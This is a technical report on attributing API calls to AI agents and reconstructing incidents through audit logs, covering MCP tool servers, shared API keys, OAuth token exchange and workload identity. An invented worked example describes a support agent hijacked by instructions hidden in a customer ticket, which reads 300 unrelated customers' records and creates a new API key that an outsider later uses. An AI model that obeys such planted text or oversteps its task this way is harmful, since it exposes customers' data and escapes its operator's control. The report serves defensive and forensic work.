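# Audit Logs That Name the Agent: Attributing API Calls and Reconstructing What a Compromised Agent Did

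## Credentials, agents, sessions and audit logs

An audit log is a chronological record of who gained access to a computer system, what they did there, and when. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary uses *audit log* for any record of accesses and operations over a period, and *audit trail* for a record good enough to reconstruct the events around an operation from beginning to result. A single entry that shows who did what, when, with what authority and with what result is an audit record.

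For a long time the "who" was either a person with an account or a program whose developers had written out its steps in advance, but increasingly it is an AI agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act at its own discretion. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a shorter definition from the developer Simon Willison, in which a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Many of these tools are thin layers over an API (application programming interface), which one program uses to request data or an action from another. An agent picks its calls as it runs, so an investigator can't learn what it would have done by reading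 source code, as they could with an ordinary program, and the log may be the only account of what it did.

Standards bodies are still working out how such a log should identify an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project that would, among other things, link each action to the non-human identity behind it. They were asking industry quite basic questions, for instance whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as soliciting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's word for AI.)

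### Type, model, instance and session

The worked example from here on is an invented supplier of machine parts. It runs 50 copies of a customer-support agent that answers tickets about orders. "The agent" could mean several things at this company, and a log has to distinguish between them.

The agent type is the design, which consists of the program, its standing instructions and its tools. The supplier has released this one as "support-agent 4.2". The model is the language model that the program calls. The supplier rents it from another company, and many unrelated programs use the same one. An agent instance is one running copy of the agent, and the supplier numbers its instances from 1 to 50. A session is one bounded run of an instance on one task, here one ticket from opening to reply.

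The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a faulty instruction in version 4.2 affects all 50 instances, whereas a malicious ticket at first affects one session of one instance. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent's identity should include details of its model, version and capabilities. In practice, South writes, the identity is often just a client ID, the identifier that a service assigns to a registered application.

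Sessions are also less self-contained than the definition suggests. The kind of agent that Pirch and colleagues examined keeps memory files that outlast a session, and its software condenses the history when it grows too long. Malicious text can survive condensing and influence later behaviour. An agent may therefore misbehave in a later session than the one in which it read the malicious text.

### The path of one call

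All 50 instances reach the supplier's order system through one shared API key, K1. Suppose a customer asks where order 88213 is, and the ticket goes to instance 8.

The agent's runtime, the conventional program around the model, first loads the session's history, any relevant memory and the descriptions of the available tools. It combines these with the customer's message into a list of messages, which it sends to the model. The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The runtime parses the reply and calls the tool, because the model itself executes nothing. The runtime then appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

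The supplier's tool is on a separate machine, a tool server. It offers a single tool, `order_api`, which forwards any request that the order system accepts. The tool server holds K1 and attaches it to each request. Four machines thus handle the call, and each can write a log entry. In simplified form, the invented entries look like this:

```
model server   13:40:06  key=M1  reply=tool call (order_api)
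agent runtime  13:40:06  instance=8  session=T-5190  tool=order_api  order=88213
tool server    13:40:07  client=support-agent/4.2  tool=order_api  order=88213
order API      13:40:07  key=K1  GET /orders/88213  status=200
```

The company that rents out the model owns the model server. It knows which customer account is paying (M1 is the supplier's key there), what text came in and what reply went out. It does not know whether the runtime carried out the tool call, and sees a result only if the runtime includes one in the next message list.

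The runtime can record the most, because it alone handles the ticket, the model's reply, the tool call and the result, and it can identify its own instance and session. Pirch and colleagues point out that the core of the runtime can log every event and action. But in their assessment, three of the four open-source agents they examined had no system logging, and the fourth, NemoClaw, had it only in part. The runtime also can't log any further action that the order system triggers behind its API, because it receives only the tool's answer.

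The protocol affects what information a tool server can receive about its caller. The supplier uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, which South describes as the leader in adoption. Its main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under this release, each request is self-contained and can include the client's name and version. The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that clients "SHOULD" identify themselves this way, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. The name is also self-declared. In the entry above, "support-agent/4.2" is an agent type, and all 50 instances send the same one. A tool server can also require a token, which provides whatever information it establishes about the caller, but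 the supplier's server does not require one.

The July release also removed the protocol's own sessions, along with the header that carried their identifier, so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of who is calling. Developers who want the agent's session in the tool server's log therefore have to add it themselves. The release also deprecates the protocol's built-in logging feature in favor of ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for telemetry.

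The order API comes last. South notes that a tool server has to make its own authenticated request to the service behind it, and that MCP had not fully standardised how. At the supplier, this request carries K1 and comes from the tool server's network address. The order API can record the key, the address, the order number, the time and the result (status 200 means success). The request does not identify instance 8, its session or the ticket.

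This arrangement also occurs outside the invented company. Model Context Protocol guidance describes tool servers that present one fixed client ID to an outside API, whichever client made the request. Other servers pass the agent's own token through to the API. The specification prohibits passing tokens through, partly because the tool server may be unable to tell its clients apart and the API's log may attribute the request to a source other than the server that forwarded it.

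### Credentials and authority

A credential is anything a caller presents to gain access, such as an API key, a token or a certificate. K1 is an API key, a long-lived secret string that grants access to whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says that static keys do not prove identity, because any person or service that obtains one can call the API. It adds that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

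A bearer token has the same weakness in a milder form. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. OAuth is a standard that lets a user or company give a program access to a service without handing over a password. The program obtains approval, exchanges it at an authorization server for a token, and presents the token with each request. The token can be short-lived (the sample in the specification expires after 3,600 seconds) and limited to certain actions, so it is less useful to a thief than a permanent key. But while the token remains valid, the service has no proof that the caller is the program the server issued it to.

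Logs should not contain bearer credentials. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address, because servers are likely to log the address and anyone who can read the log can then use the token. For the same reason, the entries above identify the key by a label, "K1", instead of the secret string.

Holding a credential does not establish whose authority the caller is using. The principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority an agent acts. The support agents' principal is the supplier. A customer who writes a ticket gives the agent text to read, but no authority over other customers' records. Delegation occurs when a principal grants some of its authority to an agent, or when an agent grants some of its authority to another agent.

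*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When program A impersonates user B, the receiving service cannot tell them apart, whereas under delegation A keeps its own identity and the service can identify it as acting for B. Many agents today impersonate their users. An employee gives an agent a password, or runs it under their own account, and the service often logs the agent's calls exactly as it would log the employee's. South calls this a "black hole for accountability and forensics". *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses separate fields for the registered application, the principal who authorised the action, and the actor using that authority.

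### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its principal no longer controls its actions. An outsider may obtain the agent's credential and make calls with it. Someone may hide instructions in content that the agent reads and then follows, which is called prompt injection. Or the agent may overstep without any attacker. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists these risks separately as "Identity & Privilege Abuse", "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Rogue Agents".

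Agents generally combine their developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Because this input, the message list, mixes the two, an attacker can hijack an agent with an email, file or web page that looks like normal working material but contains the attacker's instructions. In one group of NIST's test scenarios, the planted instructions were to steal data in bulk, for example by sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.

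Other documents may use "compromised" more narrowly than this report does. NIST, for example, lists among the risks of agents the harm that "uncompromised models" may do when they pursue misaligned objectives, meaning models that nobody has attacked or tampered with. Under the definition used here, an agent built on such a model is compromised once it acts outside its principal's control, whatever the reason.

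### The supplier's afternoon

On the day in question, each of the supplier's 50 instances makes about 200 calls an hour to the order API. The API's log therefore grows by roughly 10,000 entries an hour, all under K1, so an investigator cannot tell from that log alone which instance made a given call.

At 14:02 instance 17 opens a customer's ticket and follows instructions hidden in the text. Within the hour the agent reads the records of 300 customers unrelated to the ticket. It also creates a second API key, K2. It can do this because K1, which the supplier never restricted, can create further keys, and because the `order_api` tool forwards that request like any other.

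An outsider then gets K2 and uses it that evening to call the order API from their own machine. The calls do not pass through instance 17, its runtime or the tool server, and the API accepts them because K2 is a valid key.

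## What a log keyed on credentials can and cannot show

The supplier's order API recorded these eight entries, among thousands of others, on the day instance 17 followed the malicious ticket:

```
14:03:11  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     GET /orders/88341     200
14:03:12  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     GET /customers/4471   200
14:09:40  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     GET /customers/2093   200
14:09:41  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     GET /customers/1620   200
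14:21:05  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     GET /customers/7716   200
14:21:05  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     GET /orders/88197     200
14:38:26  key=K1  from=10.0.4.20     POST /keys            201  created=K2
19:46:52  key=K2  from=203.0.113.77  GET /customers/5120   200
```

The address 10.0.4.20 belongs to the tool server, through which all 50 instances reach the API. Four customer records were read with K1, two as part of the theft and two for ordinary support work, but the log entries don't show which were which.

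Now suppose the supplier had changed its runtime and tool server to pass on three more values with each request, and the order API to record them. The values are the agent instance, the session, and the customer whose ticket the session is answering. The addresses would be the same, so this version omits them:

```
14:03:11  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  customer=3058  GET /orders/88341    200
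14:03:12  key=K1  instance=31  session=T-5374  customer=4471  GET /customers/4471  200
14:09:40  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  customer=3058  GET /customers/2093  200
14:09:41  key=K1  instance=8   session=T-5428  customer=1620  GET /customers/1620  200
14:21:05  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  customer=3058  GET /customers/7716  200
14:21:05  key=K1  instance=44  session=T-5519  customer=6902  GET /orders/88197    200
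14:38:26  key=K1  instance=17  session=T-5371  customer=3058  POST /keys           201  created=K2
19:46:52  key=K2  instance=-   session=-       customer=-     GET /customers/5120  200
```

Customer 3058 wrote the ticket in session T-5371, yet instance 17 used that session to read the records of customers 2093 and 7716.

| Question | Keyed on K1 | With instance, session and customer |
|---|---|---|
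| When did someone read customer 2093's record? | 14:09:40 | 14:09:40 |
| Which credential did the caller use? | K1 | K1 |
| Which instance made the call? | Any of 50 | Instance 17 |
| Did the ticket come from that customer? | Unknown | No, from customer 3058 |
| What else happened in the same session? | Unknown | The other reads and the creation of K2 |
| Who created K2? | Someone using K1 | Instance 17, in session T-5371 |
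| Who used K2 in the evening? | An unknown caller at 203.0.113.77 | An unknown caller at 203.0.113.77 |
| Why did the agent read the record? | Unknown | Unknown without the ticket's text |

When the supplier has to tell customers about the theft, it can pull every entry for T-5371 from the second log and get a list of 300 people. If it had only the first log, it would have to treat everyone whose record any instance read that afternoon as a possible victim.

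If the supplier revokes K1, all 50 instances lose access to the order system. The tool server attaches the key to any request it receives, so all of them, including instance 17, regain access as soon as somebody installs a replacement key. If staff know the session is T-5371, they can end it in the runtime and leave the other 49 instances running. Neither revoking K1 nor ending the session cancels K2, which the supplier has to revoke separately.

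The order API accepts the three added values from the tool server without checking them, so a program that can reach that server could send "instance=8" as easily as "instance=17". Fixing this requires an identity that the API can check, which takes more work than adding fields to a log.

### When the agent uses a person's token

A log keyed on credentials cannot show which holder of a shared key made a call, and it may attribute an agent's calls to a person if the agent used that person's token.

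Suppose the supplier's sales manager, Priya, has an assistant agent that uses her token for the customer database. At 15:10 the database records that Priya exported a customer list. She may have done it herself, or her assistant may have done it, either at her request or because it followed hidden instructions in an email. Somebody else may also have stolen the token and used it. The entry is the same in all three cases, so an investigator who assumes that Priya exported the list will question her while the agent keeps running.

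*Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, by the identity company Auth0, illustrates this problem with an agent that uses a person's stored tokens to fetch sales data from Salesforce. A difference in device or network address may hint at whether the person or the agent made a call. Auth0 suggests giving each agent run an identifier and copying it into the records of token retrieval, human approval and the API calls that follow. This helps most where the outside service also records the identifier. Where it doesn't, the investigator may know that the agent fetched Priya's token at 15:09 but have to infer that it made the export a minute later. Auth0 sells a central store for such tokens but concedes that it "does not fully solve the audit gap".

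Agents that operate a web browser click through pages as the logged-in user and bypass the API's controls. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. For agents that call APIs, South recommends delegation, so that the checkpoint that approves each request can log both the person and the agent.

### How common shared and static keys are

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) provides the best recent count for tool servers. Its internet scan found 7,973 live servers, of which 2,312 (29%) relied on a static token or API key, 2,428 (30%) used OAuth, and 3,233 (41%) required no authentication. On about 70% of the servers, therefore, a caller presents either a fixed string or no credential.

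*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse figure from a smaller sample. In live security tests of 414 internet-facing servers, 380 (92%) lacked OAuth, and some static tokens were predictable or even empty. Servers with weak authentication are probably easier to test this way, so the larger study is likely the better guide to servers in general.

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) examined the published code of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, not running servers. Of these, 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer did the work for Astrix, a security vendor with an interest in the result.

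The evidence on agents comes from a survey that the identity vendor Aembit commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Some 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 36% of the same organisations give an agent its own dedicated identity. The percentages for these methods overlap because one organisation often uses several.

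These figures are proportions of organisations and servers, not of agents, and a static key may well belong to a single agent, so we can't use them to work out how many agents typically share a key. Sharing does happen, as when OpenAI's agents shared a package-server credential in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but we can only guess how often an investigator would face 50 suspects instead of two or three.

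### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 a thief used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce databases, which held customer records and support cases. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Salesloft, which sells Drift, held the tokens that connected the agent to its customers' other systems. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that the thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

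*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, dates the Salesforce thefts to about 8 to 18 August. The thief exported data in bulk and then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. The chat agent had no part in this, because the thief called Salesforce directly with Drift's tokens, just as the outsider calls the supplier's order API with K2.

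Google and Salesforce gave different impressions of the scale. Larsen and colleagues wrote of "numerous" Salesforce instances without giving a total, while Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reported Salesforce's position that the thief had reached a "small number" of customer instances. Both accounts may be true, since "potentially affected" is a wide category and a company with as many customers as Salesforce might call several hundred a small number. The thief probably reached hundreds of organisations, but no exact count is public.

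The logs recorded the thief's activity under Drift's name. Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user" and to review logins by the Drift "Connected App", Salesforce's term for an outside program with permission to use its API. A sample log entry in Salesforce's guide to investigations helps explain how an investigator could tell the thief from the real Drift. The entry lists the connected app, the username, a session key, the client string (a label that a program sends to describe itself) and the source address for each API call. The token determines the app and username, so these are the same for anyone who holds it. The source address depends on where the thief connects from, and the client string on the thief's software, so either may differ from Drift's.

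Those last two fields exposed the outsider. Larsen and colleagues published four client strings, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", and 20 addresses, 18 of which were exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. Salesloft pointed out that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, so customers should suspect any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere. Mitiga's *ShinyHunters and UNC6395* (2025) describes an investigation that started from Tor traffic reaching Salesforce through an app called Drift. The investigators first had to find out what Drift was and whether such traffic was normal.

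Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack with times to the second. On 12 August at 22:14:08, the thief logged in from an Amazon cloud address, and one second later requested a list of every type of object in the database. Over the next two days, the thief counted records, studied how the support team worked and checked the API's usage limits. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the thief counted the support cases again. The theft took place on 17 August from a new address at another cloud provider. A bulk export ran from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, and 24 seconds later the thief deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

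Neither of those two addresses was a Tor exit node. A search for Tor traffic alone would have missed every login in Cloudflare's timeline, whereas a comparison with Drift's known addresses should have caught the first one. But Cloudflare began its response only on 23 August, eleven days after that login, once Salesforce and Salesloft had notified it.

Salesloft and Salesforce had closed off the access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. Every company that used the connection lost it and had to authorise Drift again, whether or not the thief had touched its data. The supplier had the same problem with K1, on a much smaller scale.

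### Why the credential must stay in the record

The Drift theft is a good argument against logs that identify agents instead of credentials. If Salesforce's log had taken a precise name for the chat agent from the token, the thief's calls would have appeared under that name, and a more detailed name would have made the false attribution to the victim more convincing.

The same thing can happen at the supplier if a service fills in the agent's name by looking up who owns the key. If the order API did this for K2, it would write "support-agent" beside the calls from the outsider's machine, and an investigator would look for a faulty session that never existed. The blanks in the last line of the second log are more accurate.

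Each record therefore needs a label for the credential as well as the agent's identity. With the label, an investigator can find every call made with a stolen credential, whatever agent name appears beside it, and knows which credential to revoke. In the supplier's log, the label is also the only link between the evening's calls and the afternoon session. The entry at 14:38:26 shows session T-5371 creating K2, and the entry at 19:46:52 shows a stranger using it. If the supplier had replaced the key field with the instance number, an investigator could not trace the evening's calls back to that session.

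The investigator also needs to know which agent was supposed to hold which credential at the time. Goli (2026) recommends in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that each agent have a unique identity and a named owner, and that security teams keep a mapping from each agent to its credentials. With that mapping, a call made with instance 17's credential from a machine where instance 17 does not run is a clear sign of theft.

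### One key per agent

The simplest improvement is to stop sharing keys. The software platform etg24 requires each API key to correspond to exactly one agent, as its *Per-agent attribution* explains. In its example, a property management company has three agents and an employee runs two of her own. The company therefore has five keys and five actors in the log, and can disable one key without affecting the other four. Separate keys also bring benefits that Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* lists for API keys in general, such as an expiry date and narrower permissions.

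If each of the 50 instances had its own key, the supplier could narrow 50 suspects to one, and revoking instance 17's key would stop only instance 17. Unusual volume would also be much easier to see. Stealing the 300 records adds at most 3% to the roughly 10,000 calls an hour under K1, which nobody would notice. Under its own key, instance 17 would go from about 200 calls an hour to as many as 500. Separate keys would take some extra work, because the tool server would need a way to find out which instance is calling before it could choose the right key.

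Even then the log would identify only the instance. Instance 17 answers one ticket after another with the same key, so the investigator would still have to work out which ticket, perhaps one from an earlier day, contained the instructions. An agent may also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts. If the sub-agent uses its parent's key, its calls appear in the log as the parent's. The supplier could issue each sub-agent its own key, but a sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds, and nobody will create and revoke keys by hand at that pace.

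A separate key for each instance can still be copied, and an outsider who obtains instance 17's key appears in the log as instance 17. This is arguably worse than a shared key in one respect, because an investigator may well believe that an instance's own key identifies the caller but has no reason to believe that of the shared key, K1.

Some services subdivide the activity under one credential without any work by the agent's developer. Salesforce gives each login its own "Login Key" and copies it into the later log entries from that login. In Salesforce's invented example, an intruder logs in repeatedly as an employee called Emma Martin, and the key lets investigators connect one login from one address to the theft of the contact list and changes to 593 contacts. Login Keys would separate an intruder's logins from an agent's own, but not the agent's tasks from each other, because an agent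 that logs in once each morning does the whole day's work under one key.

### Inference from address, client string and timing

The other easy option is to keep the credentials as they are and work out the caller from what the log already contains. The network address was good evidence in the Drift case because Drift's real traffic came from a short, known list of addresses. It is equally good evidence against K2, since 203.0.113.77 is not the tool server's address. But it can't distinguish between the supplier's own instances, because they all reach the API through one machine.

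Client strings are weaker evidence because the caller chooses them. Larsen and colleagues list "Salesforce-CLI/1.0" as malicious, while Cloudflare's list identifies it as Salesforce's command-line tool, which many legitimate staff might use. Another string from the theft, "python-requests/2.32.4", is the default of a very common programming library. A match proves little alone, but it is a reason to check the address and the queries.

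An investigator can learn more from timing if the runtime kept its own log. Suppose the runtime's log shows that instance 17 requested customer 2093's record at about 14:09:40. The investigator can then look for the matching entry in the order API's log. The API writes about 2.8 entries a second, so if the two clocks may differ by up to a second either way, five or six entries are possible matches, and the customer number will usually single out one. This method fails when two sessions read the same record at nearly the same time, or when the runtime has no log, as was the case for most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined.

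These checks work best against an outsider, whose calls come from the wrong place or have no counterpart in the runtime's log. They are much less effective against injected instructions. When instance 17 read customer 2093's record, the key, address and client string were all genuine, and the runtime had made the call in the normal way. The theft is detectable because the record had nothing to do with the ticket, but an investigator can see this only by knowing which session made the call and whose ticket it was answering.

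## Giving each agent and session an identity that can be checked

The supplier's second log listed an instance, a session and a customer for every call, but the order API copied those values from the request without checking them. An agent can be identified in four common ways. The agent can declare its own name, it can hold its own key, the platform that runs it can issue the name, or an authorization server can issue a token that names both the agent and the person it is acting for. These methods differ mainly in who vouches for the name, which determines what an attacker must steal or control to use a false one.

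### Declared names and separate keys

A declared name is a name the caller writes into its own request, such as the client name in MCP. Nothing else verifies it, so any program that can send a request can forge it. It takes only a few lines of code and sorts calls correctly in ordinary operation, so it is worth having where there is nothing better. The runtime should at least fill in the name itself rather than leave it to the model. If the supplier had made the instance number an argument that the model fills in, the malicious ticket could have instructed the agent to write "8" instead of "17".

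If each agent has its own key, the service relies on the administrator's record of which agent was issued which key to name the agent. The supplier would have to create, distribute and replace 50 keys, and a thief could still copy one. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern for agent identity" because they aren't cryptographically tied to their holder and tend to be long-lived and hard to replace. Its six authors, who include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, want agents to have workload identities instead.

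### Workload identity

A workload identity is a checkable name that a platform issues to a program it runs. An API key is a secret that somebody has to put on the machine before the program can prove its identity, and it can leak from there. A platform can identify a program without such a secret because it started the program and can inspect it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a mature and widely used system of this kind. Instance 17's name might be `spiffe://supplier.example/support-agent/17`, where `supplier.example` is the trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on one issuer. The supplier chooses the rest of the name. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is writing a more general standard that permits SPIFFE names among other forms.

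Kasselman and colleagues describe a process in which a component of the platform gathers facts about a program when it starts, such as which machine it is on and how it is configured, and compares them with a local policy. If they match, the component issues a short-lived credential that binds the name to a cryptographic key. It can repeat the check at each renewal. No person has to take part, so even a sub-agent that exists for a few seconds can have its own name.

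The platform confirms the name, but the supplier has to run the issuing service, keep the service's policy up to date with what it deploys, and change its other systems to accept the new credentials. If the issuing service is down for longer than a credential lasts, the agents lose access. An attacker can impersonate instance 17 by stealing its credential and private key and using them before the credential expires, or by starting a program that satisfies the policy for instance 17. An attacker who takes over the issuing service can use any name in the trust domain.

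A workload identity may not distinguish between instances. The working group's definition in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* allows a workload to comprise "one or more running instances". According to the IETF minutes, a participant argued when the group discussed this in November 2025 that the credential itself needs to convey the difference. The supplier's 50 instances all run the same software, so a policy based only on the software would give them all the same name. The policy has to include something that differs between them, such as the number the platform assigned to each instance.

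The platform also has no information about sessions. It can detect that a copy of support-agent 4.2 is running, but only the runtime tracks which ticket that copy is answering.

Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must not have access to any credential, because injected instructions could make the model disclose it. The supplier's tool server kept K1 away from the model, but K2 would have ended up in the message list. A service normally returns a new key in its reply to the request that created it, and the tool server sends replies back to the runtime.

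### Token exchange, step by step

A workload identity names the agent but not the person it is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the 2020 standard by Jones and colleagues, lets an authorization server issue one token that identifies both.

So far the support agents have acted on the supplier's authority alone, which is why K1 opens any customer's record. Suppose the supplier requires customers to log in before they write a ticket. When customer 3058 logs in, the authorization server issues a token that covers that customer's orders, and the support portal passes the token to the runtime with the ticket. The exchange then takes four steps.

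1. The runtime sends the authorization server a request with two tokens in it. The subject token represents the party on whose behalf the runtime is asking, here the customer. The actor token represents the party that will use the new token, here instance 17.
2. The server authenticates the runtime and validates both tokens. It then decides whether this agent may act for this customer. The customer's token can help by including a field called `may_act`, which names a party that has permission to do so.
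3. The server issues a new token and returns it with its type and lifetime.
4. The runtime presents the new token to the tool server with each call.

In simplified form, the request contains these values:

```
grant_type          token-exchange
audience            tool-server
scope               orders.read customers.read
subject_token       (token of customer 3058)
subject_token_type  access_token
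actor_token         (workload credential of instance 17)
actor_token_type    jwt
session             T-5371
```

The standard has no parameter for a session, so the supplier has added the last line itself. The new token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields, or claims, that the server signs. Decoded, it looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "auth.supplier.example",
  "aud": "tool-server",
  "iat": 1785247360,
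  "exp": 1785247660,
  "jti": "tx-90417",
  "sub": "customer:3058",
  "scope": "orders.read customers.read",
  "session": "T-5371",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://supplier.example/support-agent/17"
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `aud` names the service that should accept the token. The token expires five minutes after it is issued, and both times are given in seconds. The `jti` is a serial number that a service can log in place of the token. The outer `sub` names the customer, and `act`, the actor claim, names the agent acting for the customer.

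The authorization server can confirm the identities of the customer and the instance because it checked a credential for each. It has no credential to check for the session, so it copies the session number from the runtime's request. It could reject a number that another instance is already using, but it cannot verify that instance 17 is working on that ticket.

If instance 17 had used this token at 14:09, the order system could have compared the token's subject, customer 3058, with the customer whose record was requested, 2093, and refused the request. Even if the system had only logged both values, every stolen record would have left a visible mismatch. The token's scope doesn't include permission to create keys, so a service that enforced it would also have refused to create K2.

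The actor token is optional. If a developer leaves it out, the server can still return a working token that names only the customer. The agent then impersonates the customer, and its name is missing from the logs. Even when the request includes an actor token, Jones and colleagues leave it to the server whether to name both parties. Developers should therefore decode the token they receive and look for `act`. They should also require the runtime to authenticate itself, since otherwise anyone who steals the customer's token can exchange it for others.

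Cancelling the customer's login may not revoke the token that instance 17 already holds, because the exchange does not link the new token to the old ones. A five-minute lifetime limits how long that token can still be used.

The extra traffic is modest. The supplier's session numbers rise by about eight a minute, or nearly 500 an hour, so the runtime would need perhaps 500 to 1,000 exchanges an hour alongside 10,000 API calls. Changing the order API to accept tokens would probably take more work. If the supplier can't make that change yet, the tool server can check the token, log the instance and session, and keep using K1 for the final call.

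### Sub-agents and earlier actors

Suppose instance 17 starts a sub-agent to summarise a long order history. The sub-agent gets its own workload identity and exchanges instance 17's token for a new one. The relevant part of the result is:

```
"sub": "customer:3058",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://supplier.example/summary-agent/204",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://supplier.example/support-agent/17"
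  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor and each `act` nested inside it names an earlier one, so reading from the inside out gives the order of delegation. Customer 3058 delegated to instance 17, which delegated to summary agent 204.

Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". A service that decides whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. It may log instance 17's part in the request but must not use that information to grant or refuse access.

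The rule also affects calls that involve no sub-agent. The supplier's tool server must not pass instance 17's token through to the order API, so it has to exchange that token for one of its own. In the standard's example, the service that makes the exchange becomes the current actor and its caller moves one level inward. Every token that reaches the order API would then name the tool server as the current actor, whichever of the 50 instances made the call. If the order API logged only the current actor, the investigator would be no better off than with K1, so it has to log the nested actors as well. To block instance 17 alone, the supplier should act at the authorization server or the tool server, where instance 17 is still the current actor.

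An investigator also has to trust whoever assembled the nested list of actors. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the path across several exchanges. For instance, it doesn't specify whether a server should list an actor twice if that actor exchanges a token twice. At the supplier, one server issues every token and can apply one rule throughout. The problem is worse when a chain crosses between organisations, because the investigator then depends on the last issuer to have copied the earlier names faithfully.

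### Proof of possession

The token for instance 17 is still a bearer token. If an outsider copies it from a crash report and uses it within five minutes, the log will show instance 17, session T-5371 and customer 3058, all values that the authorization server signed. Workload identities can have the same weakness, because one of SPIFFE's three credential formats is a bearer token.

Proof of possession closes this gap. When a caller uses a credential, it must also show that it holds the matching private key. There are two main methods.

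To open an encrypted connection with mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This works well when two machines connect directly, but Kasselman and colleagues warn that proxies, gateways and load balancers often end one connection and open another. The supplier's tool server also does this, so the order API would receive proof that the tool server was calling, but none about instance 17.

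With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the runtime proves that it holds a private key on each request instead of each connection. The runtime creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` field. For each request, the runtime signs a short statement with the private key. The statement includes the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signature was made with the key that matches the fingerprint, and it can reject a statement it has seen before. WIMSE is drafting a similar proof for workload credentials.

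In either case, a copied token is useless without the private key. But the proof covers only the party that presents the token. A token may also list the keys of earlier actors, but McGuinness explains in a proposal for actor claims that these are only a historical record, and the service enforces only the key in the top-level `cnf`.

An intruder who controls instance 17's machine can sign requests there, even if special hardware prevents them from copying the key. Proof of possession also doesn't help against the malicious ticket, because instance 17's own runtime would have signed every request in the theft. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a draft by McGuinness (2026), states that a verified chain of actors records which instance acted but "does not make the action safe".

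The supplier would also have to stop the order API from accepting ordinary API keys such as K2, which the outsider used in the evening. As long as the API accepts them, an attacker who can create or steal one needs neither a token nor a private key.

### The IETF's framework for agents

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines these methods into a framework, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which treats an agent as a kind of workload and uses no new protocol. Each agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name. The platform issues short-lived credentials, which the agent uses to authenticate itself and obtain OAuth tokens. The draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs and lists the minimum information each event must contain.

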